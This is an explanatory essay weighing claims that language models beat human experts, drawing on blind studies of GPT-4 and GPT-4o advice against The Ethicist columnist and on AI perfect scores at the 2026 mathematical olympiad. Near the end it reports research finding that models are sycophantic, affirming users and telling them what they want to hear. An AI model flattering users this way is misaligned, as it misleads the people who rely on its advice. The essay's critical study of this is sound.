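# Language models against human experts in moral advice and in olympiad mathematics

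## Two claims that language models beat human experts

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from an enormous body of text and then writes text of its own. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, runs on one. Researchers and companies often compare these models with skilled people, and two of the resulting claims concern moral advice and mathematics, which seem to have little in common. People who read advice on moral dilemmas, without knowing who or what wrote it, rated a model's advice as highly as that of the New York Times's ethics columnist, and in some tests higher. Models have also earned full marks on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world championship for school pupils.

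The moral advice and olympiad comparisons measured different sorts of things, so they don't support some writers' inference that human values are easier for models to learn than hard technical skill. The order of events seems to favor that inference, since OpenAI's GPT-4 already matched the columnist in tests in the autumn of 2023, whereas the first perfect olympiad scores came in July 2026.

### The column and the contest

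In an advice column, a regular writer for a newspaper or magazine answers readers' personal problems in print. The first may have appeared in 1691 in the *Athenian Mercury*, a London paper, according to *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* in Scientific American. Modern columns cover subjects such as office politics and etiquette. *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) drew on ten columns for its surveys, including *Ask a Manager*, *Dear Abby* and *Miss Manners*.

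*The Ethicist* is a weekly advice column in the New York Times's magazine, written by Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University. Readers ask him what they ought to do in awkward situations, and their letters have covered infidelity, moving unattended beach gear, and paying admission to a Confederate historical site. Most advice columnists are not academic philosophers, so Appiah is about as strong a candidate for "expert" as the genre has. But there is no answer key for checking his replies, and two thoughtful readers can disagree with them for good reasons.

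According to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the competition began in Romania in 1959, and more than a hundred countries now send teams of up to six. Contestants must be under 20 and not yet in post-secondary education. They sit one paper on each of two consecutive days, with four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth up to 7 points, so the maximum score is 42.

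Answers to olympiad problems have to be proofs, which are arguments that settle a statement for every case it covers. For example, 3 + 5 = 8 shows that one pair of odd numbers has an even sum. Writing any two odd numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, and their sum as 2(a + b + 1), proves that the sum is always even. Olympiad problems are much harder than this, though they don't require calculus. Graders give full credit only for a complete and correct solution in the form of a proof, according to *International Mathematical Olympiad*, a wiki page on the competition mathematics site Art of Problem Solving.

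About half of the contestants win a medal, in a ratio of roughly one gold to two silvers to three bronzes, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. Medals take fewer points than an outsider might expect. At the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, the New Zealand team's *2026 IMO Results* (2026) lists a silver medal for 25 points, a bronze for 16, and honourable mentions for two team-mates with 15. Only 7 of that year's 666 contestants got full marks, the news agency AFP reported, and two of them were on the American team, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026).

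### What an expert baseline consists of

An expert baseline is a human expert's performance on the same tasks as a model, which researchers compare with the model's performance. Every such comparison has five parts. Suppose a café owner wants to know whether a machine makes better coffee than her barista. She needs some orders for both to fill (a sample of tasks), the barista (a human performer), someone to taste the cups (a judge), a rule for what makes a cup good (a criterion), and a measure of how often or by how much one side wins (a margin). Changing any of these may change the result. For example, the machine will look better if the barista is new to the job or if the judge has unusual tastes that its coffee happens to suit.

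People most often leave the criterion unstated, meaning whatever decides that an answer is good. In a sprint the criterion is the clock, and in a baking contest it is the judges' taste. An onlooker with a stopwatch can confirm who won the sprint but has to take the judges' word for who won the baking contest.

Most published guidance for testing AI systems concentrates on the human performer, and an earlier comparison shows why. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) re-examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks. The best systems outscored the human baseline on six of them. But on almost all ten tasks, the people had answered only a small subset of the questions that the systems answered. In the worst case, a set of yes-or-no questions, they answered only 100, or 3% of the test. On another task, the human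 performers were crowd workers who earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that the pay explains part of the machines' lead.

Two later papers set rules for reporting human baselines. Under the checklist in *BetterBench* (2024), a test earns full points for its human baseline only if its makers report how people performed and explain how they obtained the figure, including whether the people were average or expert. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, developers state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's.

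*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) makes the most demanding proposal. A large sample of people would do the same tasks as the model, with the same instructions, response format and tools, and researchers would report the percentage of people the model outperforms. The test questions would be kept private beforehand, and an independent third party would audit the results. The sample would be a cross-section of adults with at least a secondary education, so the results would show how a model compares with people in general. Comparing a model with experts needs the same care but is harder because experts are scarce and expensive.

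### The advice comparison

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school, set out the ethics claim most fully in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. Their tasks were twenty letters to *The Ethicist*, all printed by the New York Times after GPT-4's release in March 2023. This timing was meant to rule out the possibility that the model had memorised the replies.

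Appiah was the only human expert in the comparison, which used replies he had already published for newspaper readers, not ones written for a contest. Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 one of his replies as an example of style. This was sensible, because they wanted raters to compare the advice and not the writing, but it means that some of GPT-4's delivery came from the expert it was compared with.

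The judges were 100 people from an online survey platform, 69 MBA students, and a panel of 18 academics and clergy, one of whom never responded. None of them knew which advice came from GPT-4. Some judges rated single pieces of advice for usefulness from 1 to 7, while others saw both replies to a letter and picked the more useful one. The ratings showed no significant difference, and in the direct choice judges picked GPT-4's reply 57% of the time.

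The criterion was therefore usefulness as readers perceived it. This is a form of perceived quality, which means how good an answer seems to the people who rate it, and it can differ from how good the answer is. A customer who can't see inside the engine may prefer a mechanic who explains everything patiently to a gruff one who actually found the fault. Meincke and colleagues define the quality of advice as its perceived usefulness or the raters' preference for it, and they acknowledge that their participants judged the advice and its delivery together. Howe and colleagues also measured perceived quality, by asking participants which of two answers was more balanced, more complete, more empathetic, more helpful and simply better.

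The result still has some value. People read advice columns because they find them useful, and few would have predicted in 2020 that readers would find a machine's advice as useful as Appiah's. But the comparison cannot show whether anyone who followed the advice would have acted rightly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objected to the judges in particular. He told Scientific American that he saw no reason to trust crowd workers' average verdict on a quick read more than a reply Appiah had thought about at length. The Wharton panel of academics and clergy partly answers his objection, but it had only 17 members, and they were still reporting what they found useful.

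### The olympiad comparison

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (the firm behind the app RedNote), announced that their models had each scored 42 out of 42 at that month's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The models were given the same six problems as the contestants. According to AFP, the companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, and had to submit their answers within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited any human intervention and that the companies submitted the solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. The solutions had to meet the usual olympiad standard of a complete and correct proof.

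The olympiad comparison comes close to what Burnell and colleagues ask for in several ways. The problems were new, the people and the models answered the same questions, outside graders marked the work, and the models' scores can be compared with the full distribution of human scores. The comparison is weakest on working conditions. Contestants have a desk and four and a half hours a day, and a time limit is hardly the same constraint for a company's computers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* would require a developer to report a difference like that next to the score.

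Olympiad contestants are experts at olympiad problems, and quite a few professional mathematicians would probably struggle to keep up with them under exam conditions. But most of the contestants are teenagers, and no professional mathematician took the test. The models scored 42, outscoring 659 of the 666 contestants (about 99%) and tying with the other seven.

The highest possible olympiad score is 42, so the test cannot measure differences in ability above that level. This limit hardly mattered for the comparison with the best contestants in 2025, when Google DeepMind's model scored 35 and five contestants scored 42 (Dawn, 2025). Once a model also scores 42, the score cannot show whether it is a little better than those contestants, far better, or no better at all. The advice ratings in the Wharton study also had a maximum, 7, but the average was around 5, so a better adviser could still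 have scored higher.

### What "superhuman" would take

People sometimes describe both results as superhuman. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Scientific American that language models have "a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations". His reason was that no person can take in as many books and social experiences as a model does. In the same remark he compared the models with the average human, which is a much lower standard. The breadth of a model's reading is at most a reason to expect good judgment from it, not a measure of that judgment.

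The word "superhuman" is more useful with a stricter meaning. A system is superhuman at a task when it does better than the best humans, by a criterion that does not just measure what people like. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long multiplication because it beats the fastest person, and anyone can check its answers with pencil and paper, whether or not they like them. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also qualifies. Declerck and colleagues cite that match as a comparison with the best possible human, in contrast to the vague "human baselines" common in language research.

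The judges' preference for GPT-4's advice over Appiah's shows that they liked it more, not that it was better, and this would be true even if they had preferred it every time. The olympiad result has a suitable criterion, but it does not show that a language model beat human experts, because seven people under 20 did equally well and the mathematicians who might have done better were not eligible. Testing that claim would take harder problems, with research mathematicians attempting them for comparison.

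## Studies that compared model advice with advice columnists

Most of the evidence that a model can match a professional at giving moral advice comes from four studies. Three compared models with one or more newspaper columnists, and the fourth compared them with a class of undergraduates. All four tested OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, and the judges didn't know whether a person or a model had written each answer. Most of the judges were members of the public who are paid to take online surveys.

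### Ten columns and two surveys

Howe and colleagues were at least as interested in empathy as in ethics. Earlier researchers had found that people rated ChatGPT's answers to medical questions above doctors' answers. But those doctors were writing short replies on an internet forum, averaging 52 words, and weren't trying to comfort anyone. Columnists usually try to comfort people, so they make a fairer comparison.

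Howe and colleagues picked five questions at random from each of ten columns, so only five of the fifty came from *The Ethicist*. The rest came from columns that deal largely with etiquette, family and work. The results are therefore good evidence about advice columnists in general but rather weak evidence about Appiah. In June 2023 Howe and colleagues gave GPT-4 each question with only an instruction to respond, kept the first answer, and deleted giveaways such as "I am a chatbot".

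Their first survey recruited 404 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read one question with two unlabelled answers and chose the better answer on each of five qualities, such as empathy and helpfulness, with no option to call a tie. Participants favored GPT-4's answers on all five. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one of the answers and asked which. Only 54% got it right, which is not reliably better than guessing.

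GPT-4's answers averaged 281 words and the columnists' averaged 142, so readers may have felt that they were getting more from the longer answer. Howe and colleagues therefore ran the survey again with 401 new participants, giving GPT-4 a word limit for each question equal to the length of the columnist's reply, which brought its average down to 143 words. GPT-4 again won on all five counts, and 49% of participants guessed the source correctly.

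Howe and colleagues show the size of these wins only in a chart, but the test statistics for their second survey imply that about 73% of participants thought GPT-4's answer was better, 77% thought it more complete, and 69% thought it more empathetic, which was its narrowest win. These figures should be close, because the same method reproduces the one preference share they give as a number for that survey. The length of the answers can't account for margins this large.

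Each survey ended by asking participants whether they would rather have a human or a computer answer a social dilemma of their own. In the first survey 77% chose a human, and in the second 85% did, although most of them had just picked the computer's answer over a professional's. Howe and colleagues point out that nobody had told the participants which answer was the computer's. They suspected that people who learned they had preferred the computer's answer might become more willing to consult one.

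### Twenty letters to The Ethicist

The Wharton comparison has a stronger baseline for ethics in particular, because every human reply in it was Appiah's. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), a working paper, reported a first round of ratings. The 2026 article by Meincke and colleagues reanalysed those ratings as a pilot study and added a larger experiment. It is a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before researchers collect their data, so that they can't drop a disappointing result. The journal accepted the plan in September 2024, so this safeguard covers the larger experiment but not the ratings from 2023.

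The twenty letters appeared between May and August 2023, after the training data for this version of GPT-4 ended in September 2021, but Terwiesch and Meincke think that data probably included some of Appiah's earlier columns. The study by Howe and colleagues was less protected against memorised replies, because its questions went back to November 2019 and GPT-4's training data may have included some of the older ones with the columnists' answers.

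One of the letters came from a man whose trust fund pays him $25,000 a month. In ten years of marriage he had never told his spouse, a doctor who works long hours and believes that he is a consultant. He asked whether he should reveal it. GPT-4 nudged him towards telling the truth, partly because the doctor might have chosen to work less knowing about the money. The reply was four paragraphs long, as instructed. Terwiesch and Meincke had adjusted their instructions until GPT-4's replies resembled Appiah's in length and layout (323 words on average against his 343), and then generated only one reply to each letter.

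Ideally, the letter-writers would have said which advice helped, but the letters are anonymous, so raters had to imagine that the dilemma was their own.

All three groups rated Appiah and GPT-4 almost equally on the seven-point usefulness scale. Laypeople gave them averages of 5.05 and 5.06 respectively, MBA students 4.27 and 4.21, and the panel of academics and clergy 4.94 and 4.92. Meincke and colleagues later estimated the overall gap at 0.11 points in GPT-4's favour, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from 0.26 points in Appiah's favour to 0.48 in GPT-4's. If readers had found Appiah half a point more useful on average, the difference would very probably have shown up in the ratings.

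In the forced choices, laypeople chose GPT-4's advice 311 times out of 517 (about 60%, though the 2026 article gives 59.6%), MBA students chose it 135 times out of 263 (51.3%), and the experts chose it 61 times out of 110 (55.5%). Only the laypeople's preference was statistically significant.

The experts' figure has attracted the most interest, since sceptics would most want to hear from experts, and it is also the least certain of the three. Meincke and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.23, which means that experts chose GPT-4 about 123 times for every 100 times they chose Appiah. A ratio of 1 would mean that they chose each equally often. But the 95% interval runs from 0.51 to 3.00, which is equivalent to a range from choosing Appiah's advice two times out of three to choosing GPT-4's three times out of four. The data are therefore consistent with a clear preference for either source,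 or with no preference.

The interval is this wide because only eleven experts made the 110 choices, about ten each. An expert's choices reflect that person's taste, so someone who dislikes GPT-4's manner in one letter will probably dislike it in others.

Meincke and colleagues accept that the small sample probably explains why the experts' preference wasn't significant. Even so, they write that the study established that experts judge the model's advice as equally valuable, and Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, told readers that ethics professors and clergy "could not tell" which advice was more useful. Eleven people can't establish that. The MBA students' result is much better evidence of a near-tie, since its interval corresponds to choosing GPT-4 somewhere between 43% and 60% of the time. (The article prints a narrower interval for the students' odds ratio,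 but it doesn't match the coefficient from which it should follow.)

The expert panel had thirteen academics, four pastors and a rabbi. Terwiesch and Meincke recruited them largely through personal networks and mostly took academics from outside the United States, who were less likely to read the column. They reasonably call the selection "somewhat arbitrary". Each expert received $250, and they took the job seriously, spending a median of 39 minutes on the choices. The blinding was imperfect. According to Terwiesch and Meincke, most students and experts worked out by the end that some of the advice came from an AI, although they said they couldn't tell which.

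### What happens when raters know the source

Howe and colleagues did not settle whether people would become more open to a machine's advice after learning that they liked it. The larger Wharton experiment is relevant because it varied whether raters were told which answer came from the model and which from the person. Meincke and colleagues randomly divided 642 people from the survey platform Prolific into three groups, and each person considered five of the twenty letters.

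One group of 219 people read only the letters and said whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI for 27.4% of the letters. Another group of 211 read both replies with truthful labels and picked GPT-4's as more useful 46.8% of the time. The remaining 212 read the same replies without labels and picked GPT-4's 53.7% of the time.

The labels therefore lowered GPT-4's result by about seven percentage points. This is the cleanest comparison in the experiment because both groups answered the same question about the same texts and people were randomly assigned to see the labels or not. Usefulness ratings moved in the same direction. People rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points above GPT-4's when they saw the labels, but 0.11 points below it when they didn't, a gap small enough to be noise.

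The much larger jump from 27.4% to 46.8% is harder to interpret because Meincke and colleagues changed the wording of a question after registering their plan. People who hadn't seen any advice said which source they would prefer to receive advice from, whereas people who had seen it said which piece was more useful. Someone can find a machine's reply more useful and still want a human to answer, and the 77% and 85% in the earlier surveys suggest that this is common. Meincke and colleagues present the jump as a sign that aversion to algorithms fades once people see how good the advice is, but they concede that the change of wording may account for part of it.

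The unlabelled group also effectively repeated the 2023 test in which lay readers had to choose between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's, with more people and a reviewed plan. Readers chose GPT-4 about 54% of the time, down from about 60%. The later figure is probably the better single estimate of how often ordinary readers prefer GPT-4 to Appiah. However, a programming error removed the planned attention checks, and inattentive raters would pull any preference towards 50%.

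For four letters, contrary to the general pattern, people who had read the advice were less inclined to choose the AI than the group asked before reading any. These included the questions about moving unattended beach gear and paying admission to a Confederate site. Meincke and colleagues noticed that these letters were less emotional than the others, and that Appiah told the reader plainly what to do while GPT-4's advice was abstract.

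Two other studies appear to show a far stronger effect of perceived authorship. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025) asked 43 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists in Sweden to compare GPT-4's replies to readers with replies by the mental-health columnists of the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. Without being told the source, they identified which reply was which 45% of the time, no better than chance. In 93.55% of cases, they preferred the reply they believed an expert had written. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), 153 people judged answers that laypeople and two older GPT-3.5 models had given to moral dilemmas. They also agreed less with the answers they believed a machine had written.

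The 93.55% is weak evidence of prejudice against machines, because the clinicians guessed the author after reading the reply. A clinician who found a reply wise and well-judged would naturally conclude that a colleague had written it, in which case liking the reply led to the belief about its author. Garcia and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation. In the most harrowing dilemmas, their participants agreed more with the models' answers and tended to believe, wrongly, that the answers they found acceptable came from humans. The Wharton experiment avoided this problem by assigning labels at random, so its seven-point drop is a better estimate of the effect of disclosure than the clinicians' 93.55%.

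### The comparative Moral Turing Test

Some researchers describe results like these as passing the Moral Turing Test. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a computer should count as intelligent if human judges, questioning it and a person, couldn't tell which was which. In 2000 Allen, Varner and Zinser considered a version in which the judges question both about morality. They pointed out that a machine could fail by giving noticeably better answers than the person, because the judges could then tell which was the machine.

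In the proposed comparative Moral Turing Test, judges compare a human's responses with a machine's and say which are more moral, rather than trying to identify the machine. The machine passes if the judges find its responses at least as moral as the human's.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both versions on GPT-4. They described ten misdeeds. Some caused harm, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and others only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each act was or wasn't wrong, and two trained raters selected the best answer for each act. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers used its first answer to each.

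A sample of 286 American adults, chosen to resemble the national population, then compared the answers in pairs on ten qualities, with the option of stating no preference. They thought the writer of GPT-4's answers was more intelligent, more rational, fairer, more trustworthy, more virtuous and a better person, and they agreed with its answers more often. They saw no significant difference in compassion, emotion or bias. When the researchers asked who might have written the passages, more than half guessed that undergraduates had written all of them, and only seven people suggested an AI.

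GPT-4 had passed the comparative test, but it failed the ordinary one, in which participants tried to identify its answers. Once Aharoni and colleagues revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, 80% of participants identified it correctly more than half the time. Many said afterwards that they had recognised it by its word choice and length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. Participants in Howe and colleagues' study couldn't identify GPT-4's answers, but they judged only one pair each, whereas Aharoni's participants saw ten and could notice a pattern.

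The students were beginners, so even their best answers don't show how the model compares with experts. Aharoni and colleagues suggest repeating the study with graduate students or faculty in philosophy, which would be a much harder test.

Aharoni and colleagues are also wary of treating the pass as evidence of moral intelligence. They note that GPT-4 could make the usual distinction between moral wrongs and breaches of convention, but that criminal psychopaths can too. They worry that people who find a model virtuous and trustworthy may act on its bad advice.

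Strictly speaking, neither study ran the comparative test, in which judges say which response is more moral. Howe and colleagues asked which answer was more helpful or better, and the Wharton researchers asked which was more useful. The more useful reply to a man with a secret trust fund, for example, need not be the more moral one.

### GPT-4o and a change of title

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports the result closest to a pass against an expert. The description here is based on press accounts and a brief summary by Meincke and colleagues.

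According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 American adults in one of two experiments rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other members of the public, and gave the model slightly higher marks. In the other experiment, 900 people rated advice from Appiah and from GPT-4o, a newer model than the one in the other three studies, on 50 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*. They found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate.

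The accounts disagree about one detail. The Decoder reported no significant difference in how nuanced the two sets of advice seemed, while Scientific American's opinion piece *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* said that raters also found the model's answers more nuanced. The Decoder describes the experiments much more fully, so its version is probably more reliable.

These claims are stronger than the Wharton group's finding of a near-tie. The raters scored several qualities, including moral correctness, while the Wharton raters scored only usefulness, and GPT-4o may simply have written advice that people liked more. The choice of letters is also a weakness. Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data overlapped in time with at least some of them, so the model may have seen those letters and Appiah's replies. That would not guarantee better advice, but the possibility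 makes the comparison harder to interpret.

Dillion and colleagues concluded that the model had passed the comparative Moral Turing Test. It failed the ordinary test because, as in Aharoni's study, raters could often tell which text was the AI's. An analysis of the wording found more moral and more positive language in GPT-4o's advice than in Appiah's, which The Decoder says might explain part of its lead.

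The preprint's title said that GPT-4o "Outperforms Expert Ethicist in Providing Moral Guidance". The title of the version listed for 2025 says only that the model "rivals" the ethicist in "perceived moral expertise". The new title describes the experiment much better, since the raters reported only how the advice struck them. Unfortunately, the older wording circulated first, and The Decoder's headline has GPT-4o outperforming "human experts", although Appiah was the only expert in the comparison.

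### Newer models and more expert judges

No one appears to have published a repeat of the *Ethicist* comparison with a model from 2025 or 2026, or with professional ethicists as a large share of the judges. The evidence on columnists therefore concerns GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have overtaken. A few related studies partly fill the gap, but each differs from the *Ethicist* comparison in an important way.

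Franke Föyen and colleagues came closest to using qualified judges, since all 43 held clinical licences. The judges rated GPT-4's replies to readers as more empathetic than the Swedish columnists' on two of three measures. For scientific quality, they gave GPT-4 an average of 3.46 out of 5 and the columnists 3.21, a difference that could have been due to chance. However, the study was about psychological advice and used only six letters. The researchers had also planned for at least 64 raters but stopped early because they lacked time and money.

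*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with laypeople and professional philosophers. Raters saw two answers to the same story and chose the better one on each of several skills, such as spotting which facts matter morally, weighing those facts, and drawing a clear conclusion.

Kilov and colleagues' first experiment used twelve short stories from earlier research and compared the models only with laypeople. No model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any skill, and GPT-4o did better on four out of five. But the researchers suspected that the stories made the test easier. A typical test story mentions only details that matter and describes them in loaded words such as "steal" or "lie", so test-takers don't have to pick out the morally relevant details themselves.

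The researchers therefore prepared twelve new stories that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, removed the loaded language, and added answers by philosophers who specialise in ethics. This time, 586 laypeople judged the answers. They rated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model below other laypeople at identifying the relevant facts. Claude's score corresponds to winning about 41% of its pairings with a layperson's answer. GPT-4o, which 900 raters had previously rated above Appiah, scored level with the laypeople.

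The philosophers didn't beat the laypeople on any skill either, although Kilov and colleagues had predicted that they would. Philosophers may be no better at this than anyone else, or lay raters may not recognise it when they are, and the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. The human answers weren't quite typical, because the researchers had picked the best of several for each story.

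Two further studies used newer material but weaker human baselines. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters scored answers to 50 requests for well-being advice on Reddit, and rated both GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the most popular human comments. They rated GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5, the later model, on almost every measure, so a newer model would not necessarily have beaten Appiah by more. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compared people with three models at suggesting alternatives to the two options in a moral dilemma. The human suggestions won only 21% to 43% of their pairings, depending on the type of suggestion and the criterion. Three graduate-level philosophy specialists also scored suggestions against ethical checklists they had designed, but no columnist or professional ethicist contributed suggestions.

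The table sets out the four main studies, along with the two that come closest to testing models against other professionals.

| Study | Human baseline | Judges | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues | Ten advice columns, 50 questions | 404 and 401 online workers | GPT-4 | Blind forced choice on five qualities | GPT-4 ahead on all five, with and without matched length |
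| Meincke and colleagues, pilot | Appiah, 20 letters | 100 laypeople, 69 MBA students, 17 academics and clergy | GPT-4 | Blind usefulness ratings, or blind forced choice | No significant difference in ratings; GPT-4 chosen 59.6% (laypeople), 51.3% (students) and 55.5% (experts) of the time |
| Meincke and colleagues, main experiment | Appiah, the same 20 letters | 642 laypeople | GPT-4 | Forced choice | AI chosen 27.4% (advice unseen), 46.8% (source disclosed) and 53.7% (source hidden) of the time |
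| Aharoni and colleagues | Best answers from 68 introductory philosophy students | 286 US adults | GPT-4 | Blind comparison on ten qualities | GPT-4 ahead on seven, no significant difference on three |
| Dillion and colleagues | Appiah, 50 dilemmas | 900 online raters | GPT-4o | Blind ratings of several qualities | GPT-4o ahead on all but nuance, according to The Decoder |
| Franke Föyen and colleagues | Swedish mental-health columnists, six letters | 43 licensed clinicians | GPT-4 | Blind ratings of quality and empathy | GPT-4 ahead on two kinds of empathy, no significant difference in scientific quality |
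| Kilov and colleagues, second experiment | Laypeople and professional philosophers, 12 new stories | 586 laypeople | Six models, including GPT-4o | Forced choice on five moral skills | Philosophers level with laypeople; three models behind laypeople at spotting what matters |

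## What a blind preference rating measures

The raters in these studies didn't know who had written each reply, so they couldn't favor one because Appiah wrote it or mark one down because a machine did. Everything else about a reply, including its length, polish and tone, could still affect their ratings. A model may therefore win a blind rating because it gives better advice, because it writes in a way people like, or both.

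The substance of advice is what it recommends and the considerations it offers in support. Its style is whatever could change without changing the substance. For example, two replies to the man who had hidden his trust fund from his spouse for ten years might both urge him to confess because his spouse could have chosen to work less. One might be a brisk paragraph, while the other begins by acknowledging how hard the secret must have been to keep. If readers prefer the gentler reply, they are responding to its style, because both replies recommend the same thing for the same reason.

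The boundary between style and substance is blurry. Aharoni and colleagues point out that readers use word choice to work out what a message means, and therefore how good it is. A gentle opening may also be useful if it keeps the man reading, but it has little bearing on whether he ought to confess, which is what he asked.

### What the researchers controlled for

Besides the quality of the advice, at least five things could raise a rating: length, fluent writing, warm or moral vocabulary, agreement with the person asking, and persuasive skill. The table shows how far three of the studies controlled for each.

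| Possible influence | Howe and colleagues | Meincke and colleagues | Aharoni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Matched in the second survey only | Closely matched | Limited, but not matched |
| Fluency and style | Not matched | Partly matched, using one of Appiah's replies as an example | Grammar corrected on both sides |
| Warm or moral vocabulary | Not matched | Not matched separately from style | Not matched |
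| Agreement with the asker | Not controlled | Not controlled | No asker to agree with |
| Persuasive skill | Not controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled |

Length is the easiest of these to control, and the researchers dealt with it best. GPT-4 beat the columnists in both of Howe and colleagues' surveys, first with answers twice as long as theirs and then with answers of the same length. But the test statistics for all five qualities were smaller in the second survey, and the one for which answer was better fell from 12.6 to 10.2. The surveys had almost the same number of participants, so the extra length probably helped GPT-4 a little, but the comparison is rough because the researchers analysed the two surveys slightly differently.

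GPT-4's answers were at first much longer than the students', so Aharoni and colleagues told it to stay under 600 characters. The new answers were still about a quarter longer. The researchers chose not to shorten them further, because a stricter limit might have produced answers unlike the ones people normally get from GPT-4. Instead, they varied the line spacing to make the difference less obvious.

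Only Meincke and colleagues tried to match style. They gave GPT-4 a sample reply from Appiah and told it to write in the first person, as an ethicist answering readers' questions. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that GPT-4 "had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah", which may overstate the resemblance. The researchers matched length and layout but didn't analyse the wording of the replies, so GPT-4's prose may still have differed from Appiah's in ways that readers liked or disliked.

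Howe and colleagues wanted to see GPT-4's default behaviour, so they gave it nothing to imitate. Aharoni and colleagues corrected the grammar in both the students' and GPT-4's answers, and removed phrases such as "In my opinion", which opened almost all of GPT-4's answers.

None of the three studies matched the replies for warmth or moral vocabulary. Dillion and colleagues found more moral and positive language in GPT-4o's advice than in Appiah's, but measuring this difference doesn't remove its effect on the raters. They describe GPT-4o's lead over Appiah as slight, so a modest preference for such language could explain it.

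Warmth is probably not the main explanation for GPT-4's results in the other studies, though. If it were, GPT-4 should have had its largest lead on questions about warmth. In the length-matched survey by Howe and colleagues, GPT-4's lead was smallest on empathy and largest on completeness. In the study by Aharoni and colleagues, participants saw no difference in compassion between GPT-4 and the students, and GPT-4's largest lead was in intelligence. Readers seem to have been impressed mainly by how thorough and clever the answers sounded.

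Sounding clever may be enough to raise the other ratings. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a good impression of someone in one respect spreads to others. Cronbach's alpha, which runs from 0 for unrelated ratings to 1 for ratings that rise and fall together, was 0.82 for the ten qualities in Aharoni and colleagues' study. So the ten ratings are closer to one overall impression than to ten separate findings. Participants even said that one author was a better person than the other after reading a few sentences about why robbery is wrong.

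Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) found more evidence of a halo in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*. They asked 758 people to imagine consulting a chatbot about a moral dilemma. Those who found the chatbot likeable and intelligent also tended to find it moral. The survey can't show which impression came first, and Liew and colleagues acknowledge that collecting every answer from the same people may have strengthened the links.

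Warren, Nichols and colleagues (2025) challenge Aharoni and colleagues' result in *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. Liew and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that specialised language and sophisticated phrasing predispose people to see a machine as morally superior. Two of the original researchers, Eyal Aharoni and Eddy Nahmias, published a reply in the same journal. The critique is most relevant to comparisons like Aharoni and colleagues', in which a model wrote in its own style and was compared with undergraduates. It is less relevant to the Wharton comparison, in which a model was compared with the professional writer it was imitating.

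### Agreement with the asker

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026) that models affirm users more than people do. After a critic questioned their methods, they replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that any single human baseline for sycophancy is imperfect. Users treat a model as an adviser, an editor, an assistant or a neutral outsider, sometimes all at once, and expect a different amount of agreement from each.

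This problem is smaller for advice columns. People who write to a columnist know they may well be criticized in print, so a columnist's willingness to disagree is a reasonable standard for a model doing the same job.

Meincke and colleagues asked raters to imagine themselves in the letter-writer's position. A rater who does this well presumably shares some of the letter-writer's hopes, and may find a reply more useful if it says what the letter-writer hopes to hear. Neither Meincke and colleagues nor Howe and colleagues reported whether each reply took the letter-writer's side, so we don't know how much of the raters' support for GPT-4 came from agreeable advice.

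There are some signs that agreement wasn't the only factor. GPT-4 nudged the man with the trust fund towards telling the truth, which he probably didn't want to hear after ten years. In the four letters where people turned away from the AI after reading its advice, Appiah had given plain instructions and GPT-4 had stayed abstract. An adviser trying to please everyone would tend to stay abstract, but readers of those letters didn't reward it.

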